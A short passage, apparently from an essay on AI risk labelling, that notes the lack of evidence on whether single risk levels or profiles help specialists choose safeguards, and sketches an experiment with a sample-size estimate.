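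Direct evidence is scarce. Researchers have tested labels for AI products on patients and consumers, but they mainly measured whether the labels increased trust, and more trust is good only if the product deserves it. There seems to be no published experiment in which regulators or engineers judged AI systems using a single level or a profile.

Such an experiment could use pairs of systems like A and B, where one is more capable and the other has more access and less supervision. A panel would decide in advance which safeguards were suitable for each system. One group of specialists would then see an overall level, another would see separate grades, and a third would see both. All of them would rank the systems by risk and choose safeguards for each. If 50% of one group and 70% of another chose suitable safeguards, the researchers would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance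 of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Three groups would require about 280 specialists, or fewer if each judged several pairs.
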